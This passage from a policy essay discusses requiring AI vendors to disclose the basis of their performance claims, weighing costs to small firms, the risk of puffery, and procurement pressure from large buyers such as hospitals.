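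Small firms reasonably worry about cost. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from a US government agency that advises on technology policy, reports warnings that compulsory licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around established companies. Licensing, which requires permission before a release, is a much heavier burden than publishing facts about a claim. A start-up that has counted its bot's conversations could fill in the short form in an afternoon. If it could not afford a randomised trial, it could write "no comparison group" under the baseline, because the rule would only require it to disclose the gap.

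The hardest problem is that a rule covering only the claims companies make would give them another reason, on top of advertising law, to replace figures with puffery. Customers would lose little if misleading figures disappeared, but honest ones would disappear too. A law requiring every vendor to publish performance data would prevent this, but it would be far more intrusive and looks unlikely in the United States for now. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts how the federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate even the most powerful models.

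Even without a law, a large buyer such as a hospital or government department could refuse to sign a contract until the vendor completes the form, whether or not the vendor has ever advertised a figure. A vendor that didn't complete it would lose the sale, and once it had completed the form for one important customer, it would have little excuse for withholding it from the next.
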